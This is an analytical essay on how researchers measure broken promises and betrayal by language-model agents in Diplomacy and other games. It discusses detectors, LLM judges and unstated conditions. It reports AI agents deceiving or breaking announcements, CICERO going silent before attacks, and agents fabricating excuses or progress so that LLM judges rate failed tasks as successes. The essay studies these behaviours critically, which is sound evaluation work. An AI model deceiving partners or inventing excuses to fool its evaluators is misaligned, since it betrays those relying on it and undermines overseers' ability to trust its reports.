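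The private plans are only what the models wrote when asked, and Shi and colleagues warn that this text may not reflect the process that produced the action. A high rate of broken announcements also doesn't always mean that agents were exploiting one another. In the Diner's Dilemma, Llama 4 Maverick's agents announced expensive meals and then ordered cheap ones, which left the whole group better off.

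The experiment can't measure whether agents would have given notice that they had changed their minds, because an agent that did so after reading the announcements had to act next, with no further chance to write to anyone. A Diplomacy version would need to ask players for their private plans again after each message and leave time for them to send a correction. Wongkamjan and colleagues had human players enter their planned moves before each round of negotiation, which shows what they intended before they talked but not when they made a promise.

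### Why silence is usually a choice

A player who blames a broken promise on a change on the board had time to mention that change, because a round of negotiation always comes between such a change and the next movement orders. If France sees a German army in Burgundy after the spring moves, it can tell England during the fall negotiation that the promised support isn't coming.

In their example of the dropped move to Sweden, Wongkamjan and colleagues call Germany's silence deception, even though they accept that Germany may not have meant to deceive anyone. Their reason is that the silence leaves England with a false belief that affects its decisions, such as whether to spend a unit supporting Germany. That definition is too broad, since it would also cover a German player whose internet connection failed. It seems better to keep "deception" for a player who knows that the other is still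 relying on the promise and prefers not to correct them. But England can fairly complain about any silence that Germany could easily have broken.

A player who drops a promise has a good strategic reason to keep quiet about it, because a warning helps the opponent prepare. CICERO's designers built in a filter that estimated how a message would change other players' behavior and blocked messages that made CICERO's planned orders less valuable. Such a filter would tend to block a message telling England that the support was off and an attack was coming. This fits Markus Zijlstra's observation that CICERO would go quiet once it had chosen a move the other player would dislike.

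Goff's comments to Vice suggest that silence was less useful than it might seem. He says CICERO performed better even when it openly said it was attacking. He plays this way himself, because a player who admits to attacks is more believable when promising not to attack. He also says CICERO learned not to volunteer information but would usually answer a specific question honestly.

If France makes England a promise about Belgium and later changes its mind, it is up to France to say so. England is acting on a belief that France created, and it has no reason to ask a question that France has already answered. A player who has promised nothing can reasonably keep its plans to itself unless asked. Nobody expects Germany, for example, to announce an attack on a country it has never made a deal with.

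Players sometimes make the duty to warn explicit. In a conversation that Peskov and colleagues reproduce, Germany complains that Italy had agreed to warn it of unexpected moves and then didn't. Germany, which marked the complaint as truthful, objects to the missing warning as well as to Italy's moves.

Silence is weaker evidence against a language model, because the silence may be an oversight. In a simulated office chat by Wei and colleagues, an assistant promised to do a task for one person, who in some runs named a colleague to make decisions about it. When that colleague cancelled the task, the six models told the requester in at most 19% of runs, though they had nothing to gain by hiding the cancellation. Adding a paragraph of instructions that included a rule to tell the requester raised GPT-6.1 Sol's rate from zero to 88%, but two of the six models stayed below 30%.

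The models also dropped promises that nobody had cancelled, in 8% to 64% of runs depending on the model. Some of these failures came from one kind of request that left out information the assistant needed, but forgetting seems to explain much of the rest. A model playing France could likewise make a sincere promise in the spring and lose track of it by the fall. It would then break the promise without deciding to, and a judge who assumed that every silent breach was a lie or a change of mind would misjudge it.

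Some honest players also run out of time to say that their plans have changed. CICERO's league allowed five minutes for each round of negotiation, and someone who changes plans in the last ten seconds may not have time to send a message. A player who spent the remaining time writing to everyone else doesn't have that excuse.

### What notice can repair

Prompt notice is good evidence that a player really changed its mind. *We need to talk about Cicero* compares two versions of a case in which two people agree to share an apartment and one then gets a dream job in another town. In the first version, that person tells the other immediately, and in the second, says nothing for weeks. The person who gives immediate notice looks like someone whose plans changed. A player who made a promise to catch England off guard would defeat the purpose of the lie by warning England in time.

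Warning the other player before dropping a promise doesn't show that the promise was sincere if the promisor already has what it wanted. Suppose France promised fall support so that England would leave the Channel in the spring. Once the English fleet has gone, France loses nothing by sending a courteous warning, whether or not it ever meant to help. A warning sent a minute before the deadline also proves very little, because England can't do much with it.

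An apology after the orders are revealed is weaker still. Peskov and colleagues describe a game in which Russia broke two promises in a row. The other players took its excuses and apologies for lies, and Russia was soon defeated. Perhaps some of the excuses were true, but by then Russia could not show it.

Even the best warning doesn't undo a broken promise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that England has an 80% chance of taking Belgium with French support and a 20% chance if it relies on support that never comes. If a warning from France gives England time to find other help, its chance might be 50%. England would then regain half of the 60 percentage points it lost when France changed its mind. The warning would help more if Germany were eager to support England, and hardly at all if only France had a unit next to Belgium.

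Notice may also come too late, after England has acted on the promise. If England moved a fleet into the North Sea in the spring because of the promise, or gave up the Channel in exchange for it, England can't redo that turn after learning in the fall that the promise has been dropped.

Early notice could excuse France for dropping a promise if both allies had understood it to mean "I will do this unless I tell you otherwise in good time". Some pairs of allies in Diplomacy may well understand each other this way. Unlike "while it suits me", that condition would still commit France to something, because France would break the promise if it withdrew without timely warning. But England usually asks for a promise because it wants the support, and with this condition it would learn only what France currently plans and be warned if the plan changed. The formal scheme of Meneguzzi and colleagues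 also treats cancelling an unconditional promise as a violation, however early the warning comes.

When France writes to England that it needs its army at home, it is asking to be released from its promise of support, and only England can release it. Wei and colleagues explain that a promise is owed to a particular person, so a later or more senior instruction can't replace it as it could replace another instruction. England can release France without using the word, by replying "Fine, look after Paris" or by saying that it is going to Norway instead. If England says that it still needs the support, or doesn't answer, France still owes it.

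Other players can only supply information. If Germany says, "England told me it doesn't want Belgium any more," that only gives France a reason to ask England. Without instructions about who could cancel a task, four of the six models in the office chat checked such second-hand reports with the person concerned in at most 10% of runs, while the other two did so in 32% and 44%. With those instructions, the rates ranged from 49% to 100%.

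The models made a similar mistake in the other direction. In these runs, the person who had requested a task cancelled it, and a bystander then said to go ahead. Five of the six models obeyed the bystander in 67% to 100% of runs, while GPT-6.1 Sol did so in only 8%.

A Diplomacy player who passes on a false message may be doing it on purpose, whereas an office colleague who does so is probably confused. Germany, for example, would gain a lot by persuading a model playing France that England no longer wanted its support. France would then withhold that support, sincerely believing that England had released it from its promise. It would still have broken the promise, which it could have avoided by sending England one message to check.

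A release from a promise may also be invalid if England gave it for a false reason. If France says that Germany is about to take Paris, England may kindly tell France to keep its promised army at home. But if France arranged the German move itself, England gave up France's support because of a story France knew was untrue, and France can hardly hold England to the release.

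## How current betrayal measures treat unstated conditions

England can judge the army in Picardy by reading France's letters and looking at the map, but researchers who count betrayals across thousands of messages need a rule that a program can apply. That rule has to produce a result even when a promise may have had an unstated condition. The simplest rule, strict scoring, counts a promise as broken whenever the player didn't meet its stated terms, whatever happened in the meantime. Researchers have also left the decision to a judge or designed the experiment so that the question can't come up. But no published Diplomacy measure seems to openly set aside a broken promise because an unstated condition had failed.

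### Matching promises with orders

Wongkamjan and colleagues count a promise as broken whenever the promised action $a$ is missing from the player's final orders $A$ ($a \notin A$). Agreeing to someone else's proposal counts as promising the action oneself. In the notation for commitments, the formula has a term for the consequent $u$ but none for the antecedent $r$, so it treats every promise as unconditional.

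The detector ignores conditions even when players write them down, so it also ignores unwritten ones. In one game, Turkey asked Italy to retreat from Serbia into Budapest, and Italy answered, "I will do that if Serbia gets dislodged." The program that translates messages into formal notation turned this into a promise to move to Serbia. Italy didn't move there, so the detector reported a broken commitment. A better translation would have helped, since the notation has a role for conditions, but the detector's formula would still ignore the condition. If nobody dislodged the unit, Italy would have no retreat to make, the promised action would be missing from its orders, and the formula would still report a broken promise.

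In their 24 games between humans and CICERO, the researchers detected broken commitments in 1.5% of the messages humans sent each other (35 of 2,276) and 1.2% of those humans sent CICERO (63 of 5,151). For CICERO, the rates were 0.76% for messages to humans (53 of 6,960) and just under 0.6% for messages to other copies of itself (77 of 13,319).

These percentages look small because they are shares of all messages, including greetings, questions and gossip. A betrayal rate usually means the share of promises due that a measure counts as broken. If one human message in ten contained a promise about moves (an invented figure), 1.5% of messages would be 15% of promises.

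To test the detector, the researchers compared its results with expert judgments of 4,792 messages. The detector flagged 39 messages, and the experts considered 20 of them lies, a precision of 0.51. It caught 20 of the 28 lies the experts found, a recall of 0.71. With counts this small, the true precision could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.36 to 0.66. That range is too wide to put much weight on the difference between humans and CICERO, especially if the translation program makes more mistakes with one kind of sender than with the other.

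The test also compares two different things, because the experts labeled lies while the detector was meant to detect broken commitments. If a player sincerely promised a move and dropped it an hour later for a good reason, an expert might well decide that the message was not a lie, and correctly flagging the broken promise would count as an error. The researchers blame the low precision on translation mistakes and on a definition that covers only specific moves. They are probably right about most of the 19 false alarms, but some could be sincere promises that players later broke for good reasons.

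The detector also misses promises that don't mention a move. Turkey, played by CICERO, proposed an alliance to a human Italy, who replied, "Of course! As long as you don't build too many fleets". The researchers list this as a deception that the detector failed to catch. But Italy had attached a condition, and the researchers don't say how many fleets Turkey then built.

The detector can also miss betrayals in long conversations because it looks back only as far as the previous message. In one example, France and Germany discussed joint moves over many messages and agreed to demilitarize their border. Germany then moved into the Ruhr, and the detector did not flag it. This limit matters for unstated conditions because the best evidence of what two players assumed is often the reasons they gave each other several messages earlier.

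### Letting a language model decide

*Democratizing Diplomacy* replaces the formula with two judges, both copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The first reads the messages sent by the model playing France and sorts its promises into defense (such as non-aggression pacts), neutrality (staying out of a conflict), offense (coordinated attacks) and support. If it finds several promises, the researchers keep the one it is most confident about. The second judge compares that promise with France's next orders and decides whether France kept it. Attacking the promisee, supporting someone else's attack and failing to act can all count as breaking a promise.

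The researchers tracked four models from 2025 this way, for eight games each. The average betrayal rate ranged from 35.2% for Gemini-2.5-Flash to 51.2% for Kimi-K2. All four broke promises of offense and support far more often than promises to leave someone alone.

| Model | Defense | Neutrality | Offense | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 18.9% | 10.4% | 59.8% | 65.8% |
| Qwen3 | 34.1% | 25.3% | 62.3% | 74.4% |
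| Mistral-Small | 28.7% | 23.2% | 78.1% | 76.0% |
| Kimi-K2 | 49.3% | 29.9% | 61.6% | 71.8% |

Part of the gap between the best and worst models comes from the kinds of promises they made. Offensive promises made up 47.9% of Kimi-K2's total but only 25.2% of Gemini's. If Gemini had made the same mix of promises as Kimi-K2 and broken each type at its own rate, it would have broken about 40% of them overall.

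The researchers suggest that the models understand strategic cost, making promises that are easy to keep and breaking those that would limit their options. That may be true, but there are more ordinary explanations for the high rates on offense and support, and one involves an unstated condition. The judge that finds promises is instructed to count "Let's..." and "We should..." as implicit agreements. Suppose France writes, "Let's take Munich together," and Russia says no. France then has no reason to attack Munich alone. "If you agree" is about as safe an unstated condition as there could be, since a bystander who mentioned it would immediately be told "of course". But a verdict judge that looks for the attack on Munich will find that France failed to act.

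A model can break a promise of support by mistake. The instructions for writing orders list the legal moves for a model's own units, but not the supports it could give to other players' units, which it has to work out from the map. In the benchmark games, the game engine rejected between 6% and 14% of the models' orders. If a model keeps sending invalid orders, the system eventually makes the unit hold. A model playing France could therefore try to support England's fleet into Belgium, get the order wrong and be recorded as breaking its promise. The published rates don't separate these failures from deliberate ones.

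The models also played under instructions to expand aggressively and avoid holding. A model can often follow those instructions and still keep a promise of neutrality by expanding elsewhere, but keeping a promise of support means giving up one of its own moves for another player's gain.

### Where an excuse can slip into the verdict

How the judges treat a condition depends on the exact wording of their instructions. The promise-finding judge labels each promise as conditional, specific or general, and its instructions define a conditional promise as one "contingent on the recipient taking action". "I'll support you if you stay out of the Channel" more or less fits that definition, but "I'll support you unless Germany attacks me" doesn't, because Germany is not the recipient. So even an openly stated condition about a third player has no proper label.

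The verdict judge can only mark a promise as kept or broken, so it can't record that a promise never came due. If England sails into the Channel and France withholds its promised support, the judge must mark the promise as kept, though France didn't carry it out, or as broken, though France no longer owed it. The researchers don't report conditional promises separately, so the betrayal rates don't show which verdict the judge gave.

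The verdict judge's instructions then list what to consider in deciding whether the player kept its word. Alongside direct violations, indirect violations and failures to act is the line "Context matters (was the promiser under severe pressure?)". After reaching a verdict, the judge can choose from four labels for the reason:

- **Under pressure:** the player broke the promise because of an immediate threat to its survival.
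- **Opportunistic:** the player broke it to seize an unexpected advantage.
- **Strategic:** the break was part of a calculated long-term plan.
- **Chaotic:** the player had no strategic or verbal backing for the break.

The labels are a good idea because they let a judge mark France's promise as broken and add that France was under pressure, which is how an excuse ought to work. But the instructions mention pressure earlier, as a factor in whether France broke the promise at all. A judge that follows this instruction may reason that France had to save Paris and so didn't break its word. It will then answer "kept" and leave the reason blank, and the result will be the same as if the French army had supported England's fleet.

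A little algebra shows how much this could matter. Let $b$ be the share of promises that a model's orders don't match, $q$ the share of those breaks that happened under severe pressure, and $\ell$ the share of the pressured breaks that the judge marks as kept. The reported betrayal rate is then

$$b\,(1 - q\ell).$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model breaks 45% of its promises and is under severe pressure in 30% of those cases. The reported rate is 45% if the judge never excuses the cases under pressure, about 38% if it excuses half of them, and 31.5% if it excuses them all. Two models with identical habits could also get different rates if one of them was losing, because the losing model would be under pressure more often, be excused more often and so look more honest.

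Nobody can estimate $\ell$ from the published results. Neither the preprint nor the version published at the AAAI conference in 2026 reports shares for the four labels. The conference version also leaves out the judges' instructions, so someone who reads only that version would have no reason to suspect that pressure could affect the verdict. Publishing the shares would help, but they would cover only the breaks that the judge labeled as breaks. Finding the others would mean reading the judge's explanations for its "kept" verdicts.

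The four labels also describe motives, and the judge gets very little evidence about them. Its instructions have slots for the promises and the actions that followed, but none for the board position or the model's reasoning. However, after each round of negotiation, the system already prompts every model to summarize the moves it has agreed to and say "whether you intend to fulfil them". If the model playing France had written that it never meant to help England, that would be much better evidence of a strategic break than its orders alone.

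The same summary might cause some of the breaks. The model is told when writing it that it won't see the full negotiation log when it writes its orders, so the summary has to include anything important. If France's summary leaves out the promise to England, France may break that promise without deciding to. None of the four labels fits such a break well, though "chaotic" comes closest.

To check how consistent the judging was, the researchers ran GPT-4o on 50 messages at three settings of its temperature, which controls how random its answers are. The runs agreed 84% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.5. Kappa compares the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ that chance alone would produce:

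$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

The two reported figures imply a $p_e$ of about 68%, so the runs got only halfway from chance to perfect agreement. The researchers call this moderate and take it as support for their method. It shows that GPT-4o often gives the same answer twice, but doesn't show that the answer is right. Three runs of the same model would probably share any tendency to be lenient toward a player under pressure, and the researchers report no comparison with human readers.

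### Only the next set of orders

Both measures check a promise against the orders given at the end of the same round of negotiation. The board can't change in that time, so the measures rarely have to deal with a genuine change of circumstances, which makes strict scoring less harsh than it sounds.

The verdict judge's leniency is harder to justify because the pressure on France was usually already there when France made its promise. A judge told to consider pressure, but not reminded to ask when it began, could easily forgive France anyway.

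The promise-finding judge is nevertheless supposed to pick up statements about future cooperation, which can extend well past the next orders. The verdict judge would compare France's spring promise to England with the spring orders. France's army has no support to give yet, and the judge can't mark a promise as "not due". It might mark the promise as broken before Germany has done anything, or as kept because France hasn't violated it so far. When France sends the army to Paris in the fall, the verdict judge will look at the promises France made that fall. If France said nothing more about Belgium, the judge won't count the break.

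The betrayal measure in *Democratizing Diplomacy* would probably miss the paper's most striking betrayal. In the fall of 1906, Kimi-K2, playing France, gave Italy an ultimatum to pull back two armies that turn. If Italy complied, France would send an army to Tuscany and discuss a demilitarized zone in the Alps. If Italy refused, France would attack with everything it had. Italy did everything France asked, but France invaded in the spring of 1908, three movement phases later. The ultimatum was a conditional promise of sorts, and Italy had met the condition. In its private diary, France gave no hint of a changed situation or an Italian threat. It wrote only that the army in Tuscany was well placed to take Rome. This is a very clear case of an inexcusable break, but a judge comparing the 1906 messages with the 1906 orders wouldn't see it.

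### Experiments that leave no room for conditions

Researchers can avoid the problem of unstated conditions by controlling what players can promise. Wongkamjan and colleagues take their idea of a broken commitment from *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy* (Kramár, Eccles and colleagues, 2022). In that study, programs bargained without ordinary language. Two programs could agree on a contract that restricted the orders each would give in the current turn. Some programs were built to sign contracts and then break them, and others to stop dealing with programs that broke contracts or to work against them.

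No one can plead an unstated condition in this setting, because the contract is only a list of permitted orders. No one can plead changed circumstances either, because the board can't change before the contract falls due. Checking for a breach only requires comparing the orders a player submitted with the orders the contract permits. But the programs can't make most of the promises that cause arguments among human players, such as France's spring promise about the fall or Turkey's assurance that it won't attack.

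In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine language models in six simple one-round games that have no board. A model reads the rules, including everyone's payoffs, learns what it and the other players have announced, and then privately chooses what to do. On average, the models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios, with rates ranging from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash.

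The researchers assigned those announcements rather than letting the models write them, so that every model would face the same temptations, and worked through every possible combination. The rate therefore includes announcements that no sensible player would make. In one game, three people fish in a lake that collapses if they catch more than nine fish between them, leaving everyone with nothing. Suppose the model has "announced" that it will catch five and the others have announced three each. If they all keep their word, the total is eleven and the lake collapses. If the model catches three instead, everyone gets three fish, but the model has lied by the study's definition.

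Shi and colleagues deal with this by sorting broken announcements by who gains. The fishing example would be "win-win", since it helps the model without hurting the group. When a break of that kind was available, the models took it 72.9% of the time, compared with 38.4% for selfish breaks, which helped the model at the group's expense. Sorting by results is useful and requires no guess about what anyone meant, but it doesn't show whether the promise covered the case. A selfish break may have a fair excuse, and a win-win break may still let down someone who was relying on the promise.

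Even this design doesn't remove every condition. The players announce simultaneously, so each learns something new before acting, and a model that has offered to volunteer could still excuse not volunteering by saying that others had offered too. But there are no later events to dispute.

The same disputes arise once a game has more than one round. In the repeated games of *When Agents Lie*, the models wrote their own announcements, and Shi and colleagues report how often agents broke them in each of ten rounds. In a game about paying into a common fund, GPT-5.2 broke 97% of its announcements in the first round and 5% in the last. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, its rate rose from 10% to 33%. An agent in a later round has seen whether the others kept their promises, and could argue that its own promise depended on others keeping theirs. The average over ten rounds counts a broken promise in the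 first round, before any agent has seen another break one, the same as a broken promise in the ninth.

### Counting betrayed allies instead of broken promises

Betrayal can also be measured by how players treat each other, regardless of what they promised. In *Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal*, Niculae, Kumar and colleagues (2015) did this with 249 online games between humans. They counted two players as friends if the players supported each other's units in at least two consecutive, reciprocated acts and the friendship lasted at least three seasons. They counted a betrayal when such a friendship ended through at least two hostile acts, such as invading the friend's territory or supporting the friend's enemy. The betrayer was whoever committed the first hostile act.

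By this standard, France doesn't betray England by sending its army to Paris, because withholding support isn't a hostile act. Turkey's attack on Sevastopol would be a betrayal if Turkey and Russia had been supporting each other and Turkey followed the attack with another hostile act. It would make no difference whether Turkey had promised peace forever, peace until Austria fell, or nothing.

The definition accounts for the most credible unstated condition, that the other side also keeps the peace. If Russia attacks first and Turkey fights back, Russia is the betrayer. The definition deals less well with a player who attacks out of fear. When two friends attack each other in the same season, Niculae and colleagues count two betrayals, so a player who correctly guessed that an attack was coming is counted as a betrayer just like the player who planned it.

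The measure doesn't take reasons into account, so an attack counts the same whether the excuse for it is false or good. One victim in the study's data wrote to the attacker, "I'm guessing France put you up to it, citing my large growth," and added that the two of them could have come to an arrangement if the attacker had raised this concern. The attacker may have had a respectable motive, since an ally's rapid growth can be dangerous, and the victim seems to have objected mainly to the lack of warning. The data leave out these details and label the attack a betrayal. That suited the study, which asked whether the wording of earlier messages could predict the attack, but it would be a poor basis for ranking players by honesty.

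*Dynamic Coalition Structure Detection in Natural Language-based Interactions* (Kulkarni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring promises, but its detector infers agreements from how a conversation changes a player's likely orders, as predicted by a model from CICERO. If talking to Austria makes Italy much more likely to send a certain fleet east, and the two have mentioned the provinces involved, the detector may report an agreement on that move. In tests, 63% of the agreements it reported were real, and it found 48% of the real agreements.

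Applied to a large set of online games between humans, the detector found 11,008 agreements, of which players upheld 8,344, or 76%. "Upheld" means that the player made the agreed move, so this is strict scoring again, and an agreement whose unstated condition failed counts as violated. The 24% that players didn't uphold can't be compared fairly with the language models' rates of 35% to 51%, partly because the players and games were different. The detector also depends on a prediction of what the player will do, so it probably misses many promises that sounded insincere from the start, which are the ones a player is most likely to break.

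Kulkarni and colleagues then try to predict which agreements players will honor. For each player, they multiply the value of the agreement to that player by an estimate of how likely the partner is to keep it, and they combine the two players' scores. The score ranked the agreed orders first among alternative orders for the same units in about 74% of the agreements that players honored and 26% of those they violated. An estimate based only on the value of the resulting position did not distinguish the two groups.

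So players tend to keep agreements that suit them and that they expect their partners to keep. Players who break promises cite both as unstated conditions, but predicting their behavior correctly doesn't show that either condition was part of the promise. If researchers excused every break that the score predicted, they would be adding "while it suits me" to nearly every agreement and would count very few broken promises.

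*Should I Trust You?* (2025) examines offers before anyone acts on them, so it doesn't need to judge whether players keep their promises. When one player asks another to give a specific order, it uses CICERO's estimates of how good a position is to warn the recipient if the proposal may be deceptive. The warning could help England decide whether to rely on France, but it can't show whether France had an excuse for letting England down.

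### Recent work

No Diplomacy measure from 2026 appears to handle implied conditions. *Human Values Matter* (2026), a study of communities of language-model agents outside Diplomacy, defines betrayal in terms of both relationships and promises. Its instructions to annotators describe betrayal as harming an ally after expressing or accepting a cooperative relationship, "contradicting prior commitments". Annotators have to quote evidence from the log, which includes each agent's perceptions and decisions as well as its messages. That is more than the verdict judge in *Democratizing Diplomacy* sees. But it is still up to the annotator to decide whether an ally's earlier misconduct or a sudden danger ended the commitment.

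Li and colleagues come closest to recording the excuses players give for breaking promises, because they label Diplomacy messages that apologize for past moves or justify them. But they were studying negotiating tactics and didn't match the apologies with broken promises. A researcher who did could at least count how often players blame pressure from a third player and how often that player had actually attacked.

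The Diplomacy measures don't account even for a release, which is much easier to recognize than an unstated condition. In Wei and colleagues' office chat, an assistant makes a mistake if it continues a task after the requester has cancelled it, and the researchers can tell because they scripted the cancellation. But if England replied to France's warning with "Fine, look after Paris," the formula would still count the support order from Picardy as missing. The verdict judge, whose instructions have no field for England's reply, could still report that France had broken its promise.

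## Whether a betrayal measure should infer unstated conditions

Suppose Turkey promises Russia peace, Russia attacks, and Turkey fights back. Strict scoring counts this as a broken promise, though hardly any player would call it a betrayal. A fairer measure would infer the obvious condition that Russia keeps the peace too. But a judge who is allowed to infer conditions may also accept ones that nobody had in mind, which would make a liar look as faithful as a player who kept their word.

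### The case for inferring conditions

The argument for inference is that a measure of betrayal should count what the players understood by a promise, including conditions they left unstated. Strict scoring ignores those conditions, so it misclassifies some faithful players as traitors. This error is most common for the models that others attack most often.

Words alone are a poor guide to what players understand. In *Diplomacy*, an article of advice on lies and trust, the veteran player Edi Birsan imagines England saying that it wants to demilitarize the English Channel and won't go there. France replies, "OK, I understand," and then sails in. France can point out that it never promised to stay out, but Birsan thinks the perception of being lied to matters more than the words. Most people would read a promise into France's reply, and anyone who does can hardly refuse on principle to read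 unstated conditions into other messages.

But Birsan is talking about England's perception, and a promisee seldom perceives a condition that would excuse the promisor. If England's understanding counts, France's "OK" becomes a promise, but France's worry about Paris does not become a condition of its promise about Belgium. Scoring by what both players understood might well add more broken promises than it removes.

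Players share some unstated conditions, such as "unless you attack me first". A program can check that one against the orders without guessing what anyone thought. Only disputed conditions would need a judge, such as whether a promise of peace outlasts the common enemy, and the players may never have had a shared understanding of those.

Judges may not agree about such cases either. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, had four language models assign blame in 2,939 personal disputes described on Reddit. Any two models gave the same verdict on only 63% to 77% of them. Since models disagree this often about disputes described at length, they will probably also disagree about whether a promise had an unstated condition.

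The most practical complaint concerns models that come under attack. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two models behave identically, each breaking 10% of its promises when nobody is attacking it and 40% when somebody is. Model A has 10% of its promises fall due while it is under attack, and model B has 40%.

| Scoring rule | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Count every broken promise | 13% | 22% |
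| Set aside promises broken under attack | 9.4% | 7.1% |
| Set aside all promises due under attack, kept or broken | 10% | 10% |

Strict scoring makes B look much worse than A. But excluding promises broken under attack makes B look better than A, because the promises B kept under attack still count in B's favor. If an attack cancels a promise, it also cancels the ones a player kept anyway, so a consistent judge would have to exclude those too. Condition-inferring scoring considers conditions only after a promise is broken, so it replaces strict scoring's unfairness to B with unfairness to A.

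A model that stabs its neighbors or leaves its borders open will be attacked more often, so B may deserve part of its worse score. The unfairness is also probably small for now, because current measures mostly compare a promise with the next orders, and a new attack can rarely happen between the two.

### Finding a condition after the break

A judge who looks for a failed condition will usually find one. Let $n$ be the number of conditions that a judge would find plausible, and let $q$ be the chance that any one of them fails between the promise and the orders. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least one fails is

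$$1 - (1 - q)^n.$$

If each plausible condition has a chance $q$ of 20% of failing, a player who breaks a promise has a 36% chance of having an excuse with two conditions and an 89% chance with ten. Real failures are not independent, so these figures are only illustrative. But a Diplomacy player can easily think of ten conditions, since six other powers are moving units, changing allies and gaining or losing centers.

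An inferred condition can fit the events without being the reason for the betrayal. In *How to Lie Diplomatically*, White describes playing Austria and agreeing with Russia to divide the Balkans. For three game years he kept every agreement, "even when he [Russia] didn't". Then, when Russia was most exposed, White broke all the agreements in one move. A lenient judge could say that Austria's promises depended on Russia keeping its own, and that Russia hadn't. By White's account, he was waiting for the best moment. Without his article, the messages and orders might fit either explanation.

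The judge in such a case has already seen the stab. Only a failed condition could change its verdict, so it has no reason to consider the conditions that were met. It then searches for excuses much as the player who made the promise would.

Some experiments suggest that a judge's verdict can depend on whether it gives its explanation first. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva asked for an explanation before the verdict instead of after it, 22.8% of the verdicts on unaltered posts changed. Part of that is noise, since the models also contradicted themselves in 4% to 13% of cases when asked the same thing again. In an experiment about affordable housing, *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) found that asking models for a reason first changed between a fifth and more than a third of their choices. Neither experiment tested hindsight directly. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026)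 tries to guard against the risk by making judges record their evidence, with no later edits, before they state a preference.

### Birsan's comeback

A player can also prepare the excuse before breaking the promise. Birsan's example is the usual contest over Sweden in the fall of 1901. Germany has a fleet in Denmark and plans to block Russia from Sweden, but wants Russia to think otherwise. Birsan recommends that when Germany says it isn't going to Sweden, it add a reason: "as that opens Denmark to an English convoy".

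The reason makes the lie easier to tell because the danger sounds real. It also gives Germany what Birsan calls a "comeback". After blocking Russia, Germany can say it thought the matter over and realized England had no chance of going to Denmark.

In the notation for commitments, Germany promises $u$ in its message, that the fleet in Denmark will stay out of Sweden. The reply adds an antecedent $r$, that England threatens Denmark. If $r$ is false, Germany owed Russia nothing, and its lie becomes a promise whose condition was never met.

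A judge looking for unstated conditions would find good support for this one in Germany's message, which mentions the English convoy. On Riedener and Schwind's view, a promisor's stated reason limits what the promisor owes. France's message to England about Belgium gave no reason. A judge who relied on stated reasons could therefore excuse Germany, which lied, while counting France's broken promise as a betrayal even though France may have been sincere.

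Checking when the circumstances changed catches the trick if Germany makes the promise during the fall negotiation, since the English units can't move before the orders are due. But suppose Germany makes the promise in the spring, and England then moves its two fleets to the Norwegian Sea and the English Channel. Neither fleet can carry an army to Denmark that fall. Germany's reason has lapsed because of a visible change on the board that Germany didn't cause, though Germany might have been hoping for it all along.

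A judge who knows the rules well can also catch Germany another way. If Russia and Germany both move to Sweden, they collide, and the German fleet stays in Denmark, where it can hold off a lone English army. The move leaves Denmark open only if the German fleet gets into Sweden. Germany expected Russia to move there, so the block was much less dangerous than Germany's message implied.

Asking what both players would have agreed to works here too. If a bystander had asked whether Germany would stay out of Sweden even if England went elsewhere, Russia would surely have said yes, since it cared about Sweden and not about Germany's reasons. So the excuse would convince only a judge who treats every reason as a condition. A cleverer liar could choose a reason that both players share, such as wanting to contain England, which would be much harder to reject.

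Birsan describes a similar trick for giving notice. A player can mislead someone early in the negotiation, then announce a change of mind just before the deadline, when the victim has no time to find other help. He warns that this is still risky for the relationship but says it softens the accusation of lying somewhat. A measure that gave full credit for any warning would reward this trick too. But Birsan advises against making a habit of direct lies, and he thinks skilled players lie much less than the game's reputation suggests.

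### Do judges fall for excuses?

No published experiment appears to have tested whether a language-model judge accepts false excuses for broken Diplomacy promises. The nearest evidence comes from other tasks.

For *Gaming the Judge* (2026), researchers collected 800 records of AI agents carrying out tasks on websites. They rewrote the agents' stated reasoning but left the actions and screenshots unchanged, then asked nine models whether each agent had succeeded. In one version, the agent blamed website problems that had never occurred, much as France might blame a German threat that didn't exist. This raised the share of failed tasks that Claude Sonnet 4 judged successful by 7.8 percentage points, an increase of about half. Inventing progress had a larger effect, raising the share by 20 to 30 points for GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V. In another version, the agent quietly redefined the task to fit what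 it had done, which is close to adding a condition to a promise after breaking it.

Warning the judges not to trust the agents' reasoning cut the effect of invented progress from 7.5 points to 3 for Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, but only from 27 to 18 for GPT-4o. The stronger safeguards also raised the share of real successes that judges missed by 10 to 20 points. The researchers suspect that the safeguards mostly made the judges stricter rather than better at telling real progress from fake. A suspicious judge of Diplomacy promises might similarly reject honest excuses along with false ones.

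Persuasive wording can mislead a language model judge even without a false account of events. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) tested 14 language models as judges of mathematical solutions, and all of them tended to give inflated scores to wrong solutions that contained persuasive language.

By contrast, when Van Nuenen and Sachdeva replaced or supplemented parts of the Reddit posts with short remarks, such as the narrator's saying, "I don't think I did anything wrong here," the share of verdicts that blamed only the narrator rose by 1.9 points. Among the remarks meant to help the narrator, the most effective was that the other person had done this kind of thing before.

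These results are compatible if judges discount a bare claim of innocence but give weight to new facts, which is sensible when the facts are true. A Diplomacy judge with the full record could check whether Germany had moved into Burgundy, or whether Russia had attacked Turkey before. It couldn't check a claim that "we both knew the deal was only good until Austria fell", but it would have to assess claims like this if the measure inferred unstated conditions.

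### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

Even a judge that could not be misled by false facts would have to decide whether the unstated condition affected the model's decision to break its promise. The model's own explanation is weak evidence of that.

Tafveez (2026), in *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, gave four models from OpenAI and Anthropic a choice between deploying a system immediately and checking safety evidence first. Tafveez then changed one feature of the situation at a time and recorded whether each model changed its choice and whether its new explanation mentioned that feature.

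| What changed | Choices that changed | Explanations that mentioned it |
|---|---|---|
| Checking became free | 91–100% | 97–100% |
| A named report might exist, instead of loose background records | 48–80% | 20–68% |
| A problem became more likely (Claude Sonnet 4.6 only) | 30% | 92–97% |

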